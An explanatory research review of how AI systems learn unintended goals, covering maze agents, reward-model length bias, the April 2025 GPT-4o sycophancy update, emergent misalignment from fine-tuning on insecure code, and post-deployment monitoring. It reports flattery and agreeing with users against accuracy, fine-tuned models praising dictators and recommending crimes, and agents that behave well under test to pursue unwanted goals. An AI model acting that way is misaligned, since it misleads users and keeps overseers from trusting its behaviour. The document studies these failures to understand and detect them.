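Brown and Young's prediction method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, from which it calculates a value for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. When the object is alone in the maze, the probability that the agent goes for it is

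P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The method then simulates training. In the simplest case, training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, about 1.43 with the numbers they fitted. Colour and shape share the increase according to how strongly each one drives learning. For a red cross, about a third goes to "red" and two thirds to "cross". Other features can gain or lose a little as a side effect. If all values start at zero and training runs until it reaches the target, the fitted numbers give these results:

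| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

After the agent is trained on the diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red. Further training adds only the remaining 0.83, so "cross" ends up at 0.36 instead of 0.97. "Diamond" hardly changes, because little in the second stage lowers it. An agent with this history would be good at finding red crosses but would also pursue a red diamond, whose value is 1.67.

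It is harder to predict which object an agent will favour from its training history than from its other choices. The method that used training history predicted the favoured object correctly in 79.03% of clear cases, compared with 71.69% for a version that used only the last stage of training. On a measure that also counts how often the agent reached neither object, the figures were 87.71% and 77.28%. These figures are for the agents used to fit the method, but it did almost as well on agents left out of the fitting. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 78.58% of clear cases, so order had a real but small effect overall.

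Turner's plan for an agent that values diamonds relies on an early goal leaving little pressure to learn a substitute. The results in these mazes give the plan some support, because the early goal survived and weakened the later one when the two shared a feature. But the later goal still formed, and Brown and Young used only one kind of network, at most two stages of training and a single run for each training history.

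### Is "goal" more than a summary of behaviour?

Shah and colleagues say only that an agent's behaviour fits a goal, and don't require the agent to represent that goal internally. Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a "device" that follows a fixed pattern without an aim. In a small grid, they tested a path to the place where the goal used to be. Its probability was about e⁻¹⁴ if the agent was pursuing a reward and e⁻³⁰ if it was a device, so the path clearly counts as goal-directed. A path that got stuck was better explained as the behaviour of a device.

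This test rests on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains that, on this view, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals. We can only ask how well describing the system as having goals predicts what it does. MacDermott (2024) turned the same idea into a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

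Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering aimlessly may behave alike. Even when a mouse heads straight for the cheese, we can't tell whether it wants that piece, any cheese or just something to eat.

An agent's behaviour never singles out one goal, just as a finite set of examples never singles out one rule. But different goals often lead to different behaviour in some situations, and a new test can then distinguish them, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. A claim about an agent's goal therefore does more than describe its past behaviour, because new behaviour can show the claim to be wrong.

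There are also practical reasons to look inside the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. An agent with unwanted goals might also behave well during a test because this helps it achieve them.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The cheese had always been in the top-right region of its training mazes. The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances in the maze. The agent was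 more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby, so neither "seeks cheese" nor "seeks the corner" fully describes its behavior.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (grids of numbers that roughly map the maze) whose activity followed the position of the cheese. When they raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, the agent often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. This is good evidence that the network contained a goal in a fairly literal sense, as a signal for a destination that helped determine where the agent went. But some places were hard to steer the agent to, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing the channels, so other parts of the network must also have been involved.

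The signal they found was for the cheese, the intended goal. The agent therefore contained at least part of the right goal, even though it was known for going to the wrong place. Tsoy and Konstantinov similarly found that image classifiers still contained much of the information about the intended feature when their answers relied on a shortcut.

### From mazes to larger systems

The maze and coin experiments show that correct rewards and competent behaviour in training don't guarantee the intended goal, but they don't show how often larger systems acquire the wrong one. Shah and colleagues noted that they had designed many of their examples to fail, though they had come across the sphere-following agent by chance. The agents in CoinRun and the mazes also began with random weights and learned a single type of task. A large language model has already learned a great deal about coins, cheese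 and what people want before reward training begins. That could make the intended goal easier to learn, but also many unintended ones.

Experiments show that a similar split is possible in language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and Schulz (2026) built models that received the same questions with one of two trigger phrases in front. Reinforcement learning on questions with one phrase reduced performance on questions with the other to zero, although the task was identical. They had designed the models to behave this way, and they caution that natural failures may look quite different.

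## How do language models learn something other than what was meant?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then shape its answers with ratings and examples of the answers they want. Both the ratings and the examples can teach the model something unintended. Raters tend to favour long, confident and agreeable answers, whether or not those answers are better. Training on a few hundred examples about one topic can also change how a model behaves on other topics.

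### Turning choices into scores

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give the standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, for turning raters' choices between two answers into scores. If a reward model scores one answer d points above another, it predicts that raters will choose that answer with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% predicted chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

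Many different sets of scores fit the same choices. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, and this does no harm because only the differences between those scores matter later. The ambiguity is more serious when features go together. If the better answer is also the longer one in every comparison, a reward model that only counts words can predict every choice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity.

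The size of a lead matters too. When developers train a language model on the scores, they usually penalise it for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training makes the probability of each answer proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/β)

If β is 0.5, a 1-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 7, and a 3-point lead multiplies them by about 400. Two reward models can therefore rank all answers in the same order and still produce very different language models.

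A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula for choices, so the same ambiguity arises.

### How length, confidence and agreement earn points

In real data, length and quality are only loosely correlated. According to Wang and colleagues, the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of the comparisons in open preference datasets. This mild imbalance is enough for reward models trained on such data to learn a strong link between length and reward.

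Wang and colleagues trained a reward model and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The model scored the correct answer above the wrong one 87.6% of the time when the correct answer had the richer style, 70.6% when both had the same style, and 42.4%, which is worse than chance, when the wrong answer had the richer style.

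Confidence and agreement can also raise an answer's rating. A rater who can't check an answer may take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, and people often like to hear that they are right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to please or agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out how much weight DPO gives to such features. Their analysis assumes that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features, and changes them only a little. In the simplest case there are two features, quality and length. For each comparison, take the winner's quality minus the loser's and the winner's length minus the loser's, and scale both differences so that their average square is 1. Let q be the average quality difference, l the average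 length difference, and c the average of the two multiplied together. The weight on length is then proportional to

(l − c × q) / (1 − c²)

and swapping l and q gives the weight on quality. With q = 0.5, l = 0.3 and c = 0.4, the weights are 0.12 for length and 0.45 for quality, so length counts about a quarter as much as quality. More comparisons from the same source would only pin down the 0.12 more precisely.

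The formula gives length no weight if l equals c × q, meaning that winners are longer only to the extent that better answers are longer. That would roughly hold if raters chose by quality alone and the model could measure quality perfectly. If raters also like length for its own sake, or if the model measures quality only roughly, length helps predict their choices and gets some weight. Moya and colleagues treat a weight of exactly zero as an exceptional case.

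The weight does no damage as long as length and quality stay linked in the same way. In one of their experiments, a small neural network learned from comparisons in which misleading features went along with the better option. When they tested it with that link reversed, its accuracy stayed at about 25% even as they increased the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

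The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which scores each answer by combining several reward signals. These signals include whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the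 model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the original reward scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

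Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of these evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, though, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

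OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

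The A/B tests couldn't be expected to catch the problem because, like the new reward signal, they relied largely on what users liked. Similarly, a hospital that trained a model to predict medical costs wouldn't have found the bias by checking how well the model predicted costs. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B tests look good.

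OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from removing one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### When a bias moves instead of disappearing

An obvious response to a bias is to correct the reward for it. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with length. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with an existing reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. These are the averages over four runs:

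| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the model also became more confident while getting more answers wrong, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked.

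Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and answers without them sound more confident. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The shift towards confidence may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because a strong penalty also makes the rest of the reward count for less. The experiment used one small model.

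Length is similarly linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a conflict online and been judged at fault by other readers. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty might therefore also encourage sycophancy, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

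### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but whether the correction helps also depends on which answers the language model tends to write. For example, a reward model might give a careful, correct answer 2 points for its content and 2 for its length, and a brash, wrong answer 2.5 points for its confident tone and 1 for its length. The careful answer scores higher, 4 to 3.5. If the developers remove the points for length, the brash answer scores higher, 2.5 to 2.

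With β at 0.1, that half-point lead multiplies the brash answer's odds by e⁵, or about 148. A language model that starts out giving the brash answer 10% of the time ends up giving it 94% of the time. One that starts at one in a million ends up at about one in 6,700, which hardly matters. The reward model is the same in both cases, so its score on any fixed test is the same too. Such a test might show that the reward model ranks these two answers wrongly, but not how often a language model trained on it will give the brash answer.

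Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this. They constructed four cases that differ only in the starting model. In the first, the correction works. In the second, it improves the answers but also strengthens another bias. In the third, the bias moves to another feature and the answers don't improve. In the fourth, the correction goes too far and makes the answers worse. Every score computable on the fixed data is the same in all four cases, even if the testers know the true quality of each answer.

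They also proved that a different test is enough. Developers can train one language model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare the quality of their answers and any other features that might have changed. The test covers only the features that developers thought to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported this evidence. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve showed that quality had improved but didn't report whether other biases had grown, and the remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on a language model's answers. The published results therefore don't show whether the corrections worked.

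One of the re-tested methods shows that an average can be misleading. The method cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

Wang and colleagues' attempted remedy also had side effects. They calculated how each training comparison affected their reward model's errors, gave some comparisons more weight and others less, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style pointed towards the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when style pointed towards the right one. Overall accuracy and accuracy on answers in matching styles hardly changed, so the model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. It also got worse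 on a group of safety questions, a decline the researchers traced to a small class of comparisons.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues proposed adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant way, such as length. The winner of each tie is chosen at random, and training is otherwise unchanged.

Using coin tosses to choose between equally good answers pushes the model towards scoring both the same. Say a model scores the longer of two such answers 2 points higher. If the coin toss picks the longer answer, the model has already predicted this with 88% confidence, so training increases the lead with a strength of only 0.12. If it picks the shorter answer, training reduces the lead with a strength of 0.88. On average, the lead shrinks until it reaches zero. Because the answers are equal in quality, this training doesn't push down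 the weight on quality in the same way.

In the earlier example, length had a weight of 0.12 and quality 0.45. If ties make up a quarter of the data and their average squared length difference is 5, the weight on length falls to 0.04 and the weight on quality rises to 0.48.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with a made-up task of choosing the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating were among the features that determined which was better. In training, irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby and the number of employees almost always pointed to the better hotel too. The tests kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it:

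| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of training data, so the extra data can't explain why models trained with high-contrast ties did better on the reversed test.

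*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, an informal account by the researchers, explains why they prefer ties to comparisons in which the better answer is deliberately the shorter one. Someone has to think of length before building such a comparison, but a varied collection of ties also reduces the weight on features nobody has thought of, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them. The researchers have the impression that some companies already let raters declare a tie but then discard those pairs.

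Tie training still depends on someone judging that two answers are equally good. When *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that developers can't observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful study. The reply conceded that ties can't take a model beyond the best judgement available, but said they can stop it from relying on what looks good at a glance. A mistaken tie might even do harm, because if careful raters call a tie between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one, training will push the model to ignore the difference in truth as well as in tone.

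Some ties are much more useful than others. If a model already scores both answers the same, a tie has no effect on average. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore picked the ties on which an already trained model's scores differed most. With 500 such ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

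The researchers made these ties by changing details they knew to be irrelevant, for instance by deleting emojis from an answer. Nobody has yet shown that ties reduce sycophancy or wordiness in a model trained on natural preference data, where it is harder to change one feature without affecting quality.

### Narrow examples, broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 the researchers had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

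Their most informative result came from a control that presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Training on that version no longer had the broad effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code didn't have the effect either, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open coding model.

Even harmless data can teach a model something unintended. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) mention a later study by Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on outdated bird names could change the identity it appeared to have. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers. One version of the answers leaned right, one leaned left and one was balanced. All were factually defensible and named no parties or politicians.

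The two slanted versions shifted the model's answers in opposite directions on topics such as criminal justice and the environment. On a political scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a consultant, produced a leftward shift nearly as large as the left-leaning economics did. When asked leading questions, some of the models also linked race to intelligence or defended political violence.

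GPT-4.1 also did the scoring, but three other models, two of them from other companies, gave very similar scores. On a separate opinion survey, the shifts were in the same directions but small. They were also smaller in Gemma-3, an open model from Google.

Graham and colleagues also gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers in its instructions instead of fine-tuning it. This produced most of the same shift on new economics questions but much less of it on other topics, particularly with the right-leaning answers. The original model therefore already linked these economic views with other opinions to some extent, but fine-tuning made the link much stronger.

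### Evidence about an author

One explanation is that training works as if the model were inferring who wrote its data. Pretraining text comes from millions of authors whose traits are correlated, so representing what kind of person is writing helps a model predict the text. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the author of its answers is malicious, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to provide insecure code without a warning. After three examples of such code, the odds are even. After six, they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If a teacher had asked for the insecure code, both kinds of author would provide it, so the examples would not change the odds. The claim is that training on the examples has a similar effect to this calculation, not that the network literally performs it.

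This would explain the security-course control. It would also explain the bird names, since someone who uses outdated names probably wrote long ago. These cases would then be another example of underdetermination. "Write insecure code" and "be the kind of author who does harm" both fit the 6,000 examples, and the data includes no example that would distinguish them, such as a harmless answer to a question unrelated to code.

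*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training data in two open models. Training on answers written in the voice of an evil character made the models broadly malicious but left their general knowledge intact. Training on incorrect advice produced almost no malice but lowered their scores on a knowledge test. This suggests that the character expressed in the answers contributes more to malice than errors do. But the evil character's answers contain open malice, so their larger effect isn't surprising when the comparison is with honest-looking mistakes.

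Nadaf looked for a representation of the speaker in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as careful. Since only the description changed, it caused any difference in the model's internal activity. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference separately for four subjects, including code and sports. The directions for different subjects had an overlap score of 0.51 out of 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

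Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, after which it gave broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the shared directions from the model's activity throughout training reduced this rate to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions resulted in a rate of 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

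These are large effects with sensible controls, and they show that a structure already present in this model can produce the broad behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the structure is specific to misalignment. Removing it also eliminated the bad advice that the model was being trained to give, so Nadaf may have removed the model's capacity to play any bad character. Removing it only after training, while the model was answering, got rid of just over a third of the misaligned answers.

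The result of the security-course control did not replicate in this model either. When Nadaf fine-tuned it on Betley and colleagues' data, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of the first training step. Nadaf also cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein, in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear across open models.

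### Other explanations

Nadaf contrasts the author account with an accumulation account, in which training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. The broad effect would then be a by-product and have nothing to do with authors. Some of Nadaf's results fit the accumulation account, because fine-tuning on harmless data also shifted the model's probabilities towards misaligned answers by nearly as much.

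Graham and colleagues mention a more specific version, which Minegishi and colleagues proposed in 2026. Networks represent more features than they have separate directions for, so some features overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens those that overlap with it. A result from the economics experiments seems to fit this explanation. Models trained on right-leaning answers chose "starboard" over "port" 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 47% before training. Conservative economic views give an author no obvious reason to prefer starboard, so this looks more like a link between words than a conclusion about an author.

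*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes another explanation, that fine-tuning may erode a model's safety training. This fits the insecure code results better than the economics results. A loss of safety training could explain why models say things they used to avoid, but it doesn't explain why training on left-leaning and right-leaning answers about economics pushes a model in opposite directions on the environment.

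The overlap account and the author account may both be partly right. If authors who hold one opinion tend to hold certain others, a network might store those opinions in overlapping directions. Strengthening one would then strengthen the others too, which would look much like an inference about the author.

### Is narrow data a fair test?

In 2026, Minder and colleagues argued that fine-tuning on narrow data does not realistically represent full training, and they recommended mixing in ordinary data. Training on thousands of different tasks provides many examples that distinguish what the developer meant to teach from other patterns that fit the data. The insecure code lacks these examples.

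Graham and colleagues tested this by adding an equal amount of general assistant data to their economics examples. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original on all ten groups of topics, while the right-leaning model still differed on only two. In full training, 200 examples would make up far less than half of the data, which should weaken the effect further. But many companies fine-tune existing models on small sets of their own examples, and the narrow experiments are quite realistic for them.

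At least one documented case comes from full-scale training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. During training, a reward signal encouraged the playful style of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that signal gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". Nerdy answers were only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which makes goblins about 78 times as common there as in other answers.

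OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them even more often than its predecessor. A habit rewarded in one setting had evidently spread to others, despite all the other training data. But OpenAI also reuses its models' answers as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins in those for GPT-5.5. Some of the spread may therefore have come from copying these examples rather than from a broader lesson about character.

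## How is a mismatch detected after deployment?

The surest way to find out whether a deployed system does what its designers wanted is to compare its outputs with what later turned out to be true. That information is often late or unavailable, so developers can instead watch for changes in the inputs, measure how uncertain the model has become, or run experiments on the model itself. These methods need less information but miss more problems. For example, a monitor that only looks for changes can't detect a label that was wrong from the start.

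### When the outcomes are known

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the records software that many American hospitals use, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what had happened in 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

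*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. So a hospital could not use Epic's figures or another hospital's to determine how well the program would work on its own patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest reasons for the poor results. The program may not have transferred well between hospitals, and the outcome labels used to judge it didn't rest on clinical criteria. The program also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. The purple ink around suspicious moles raises a similar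 problem.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment:

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who develop sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
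| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score means different things in different places. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

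Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the test left out patients who developed sepsis in that time (last column). If we count them as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the tested cases at Michigan catches about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70).

A high AUC doesn't prevent false alarms either. Among the Michigan patients in the test, 4.1% developed sepsis. The program raised an alert for 60% of them and for 17% of everyone else, so the share of alerts that were right was

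(0.041 × 0.60) / (0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17) ≈ 13%

MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon but a smaller share of correct alerts, because sepsis was much rarer there (1.8% compared with 6.4%).

The results also depend on which alerts count as correct. If sepsis can develop at any later point in the stay, staff have to check four to eight alerts to find one case. If it has to develop within 12 hours, they have to check 21 to 35. The program produces a new score every 15 minutes, and hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

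Even the outcome in this test is a proxy. Patients counted as having sepsis if their organs got worse around the time of a suspected infection, and an infection counted as suspected only if doctors ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated was therefore counted as not having it. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and give the antibiotics, which would then make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common after the new version arrived than before, which is somewhat reassuring. But the old version had already been raising alerts, so this comparison doesn't show how alerts in general affect the records. The study also wasn't designed to measure whether the program saves lives.

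### How many outcomes does a check need?

A hospital that tracks outcomes still has to decide when a drop in accuracy is more than bad luck. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose treating this as a two-sample hypothesis test, which compares data from before and after release. Let M₀ be the model's performance before release, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop the hospital can accept. The test starts from the assumption that

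M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and raises an alarm only if the new data would be very unlikely under that assumption. The hospital can choose the rate of false alarms in advance, which it can't do if doctors only check the model now and then.

Suppose a hospital's model was 90% accurate before release and is now 85% accurate. If the hospital treats the 90% as exact and tolerates no drop (τ = 0), it needs about 250 cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it tolerates a drop of two points, it needs nearly 800. Dolin and colleagues warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. If that group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital needs outcomes for about 5,000 patients to get 250 from the group.

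Such a test is only as good as the outcome it uses, as the case of the health-cost predictions showed.

### Disagreement as a warning

Outcomes can take months to arrive, and developers would like a warning before then. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a borrower who defaults long after getting the loan and a fraud discovered only after an investigation.

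*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that uses underdetermination to detect failures. Many rules fit the training data, and they mostly agree on familiar cases but may give different answers on unfamiliar ones. D3M measures this disagreement.

During training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average of this range is the model's ordinary answer, and random draws from the range are alternative answers.

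Before release, the developers establish a baseline by picking, say, 50 held-out cases at random and drawing many sets of alternative answers for them. For each set, they calculate the share of the 50 cases on which the set's answers differ from the model's ordinary answers, and they record the largest share. They repeat this with many other random groups of 50. The largest share might, for example, be below 16% in nine out of ten groups.

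Once the model is in use, the monitor does the same with 50 new cases. If one set of alternatives differs from the model's answers on 22% of those cases, the monitor raises an alarm, because disagreement reached 16% in only one group in ten before release. The monitor doesn't need the right answers or the training data, which privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping.

If the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, the false-alarm rate is the one the developers chose, 10% in this example. Nguyen and colleagues proved further guarantees for an idealised version of the method for yes-or-no questions. This version considers all the rules that are about as accurate as the model on the original population. If none of them disagrees with the model more on the new population than on the old one, the false-alarm rate stays close to 10%. If the largest disagreement has grown,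 the method detects this with high probability, given enough new cases and training data. But if some rules disagree with the model more than before while the largest disagreement stays the same, the method raises an alarm only about 10% of the time, no matter how many new cases it checks.

These guarantees concern disagreement, whereas a hospital cares about errors. If the correct answers still follow the same rule as before, and that rule is among those considered, then a model that makes more errors also disagrees more with that rule. The paper's proof of the reverse, that more disagreement means more errors, has a gap. It requires the disagreement with some rule to grow by at least twice the size of the shift, where the size of a shift is the largest change in the probability of any event. But disagreeing with a given rule is an event, so its probability can't change by more than the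 size of the shift. The condition is therefore never met when the population changes, and only experiments can show how often an alarm means that the model has got worse.

Nguyen and colleagues ran such experiments on three datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new cases. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm when it saw 50 new cases:

| Method | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
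|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| A classifier that tries to tell old inputs from new ones | 98% | 4% | 59% |

Detectron did slightly better overall, but it needs the training data and has to retrain the model during monitoring. The classifier in the last row, which uses only the inputs, was excellent on the heart disease records but nearly useless on the photographs, which differ from the originals only in subtle ways. D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. With only 10 new cases, its rates on the three datasets were 38%, 40% and 89%.

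A good monitor should also raise few alarms while a model remains accurate. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The model lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing numbers of older patients, its accuracy clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best of the other methods.

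### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The simplest monitors test only whether the model's inputs have changed, which practitioners call drift. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. The mix of patients can change (covariate shift), a disease can become more or less common, as flu does in winter (label shift), or the same symptoms can come to mean something different (concept drift). Pure concept drift doesn't change the inputs, so no test of inputs can detect it.

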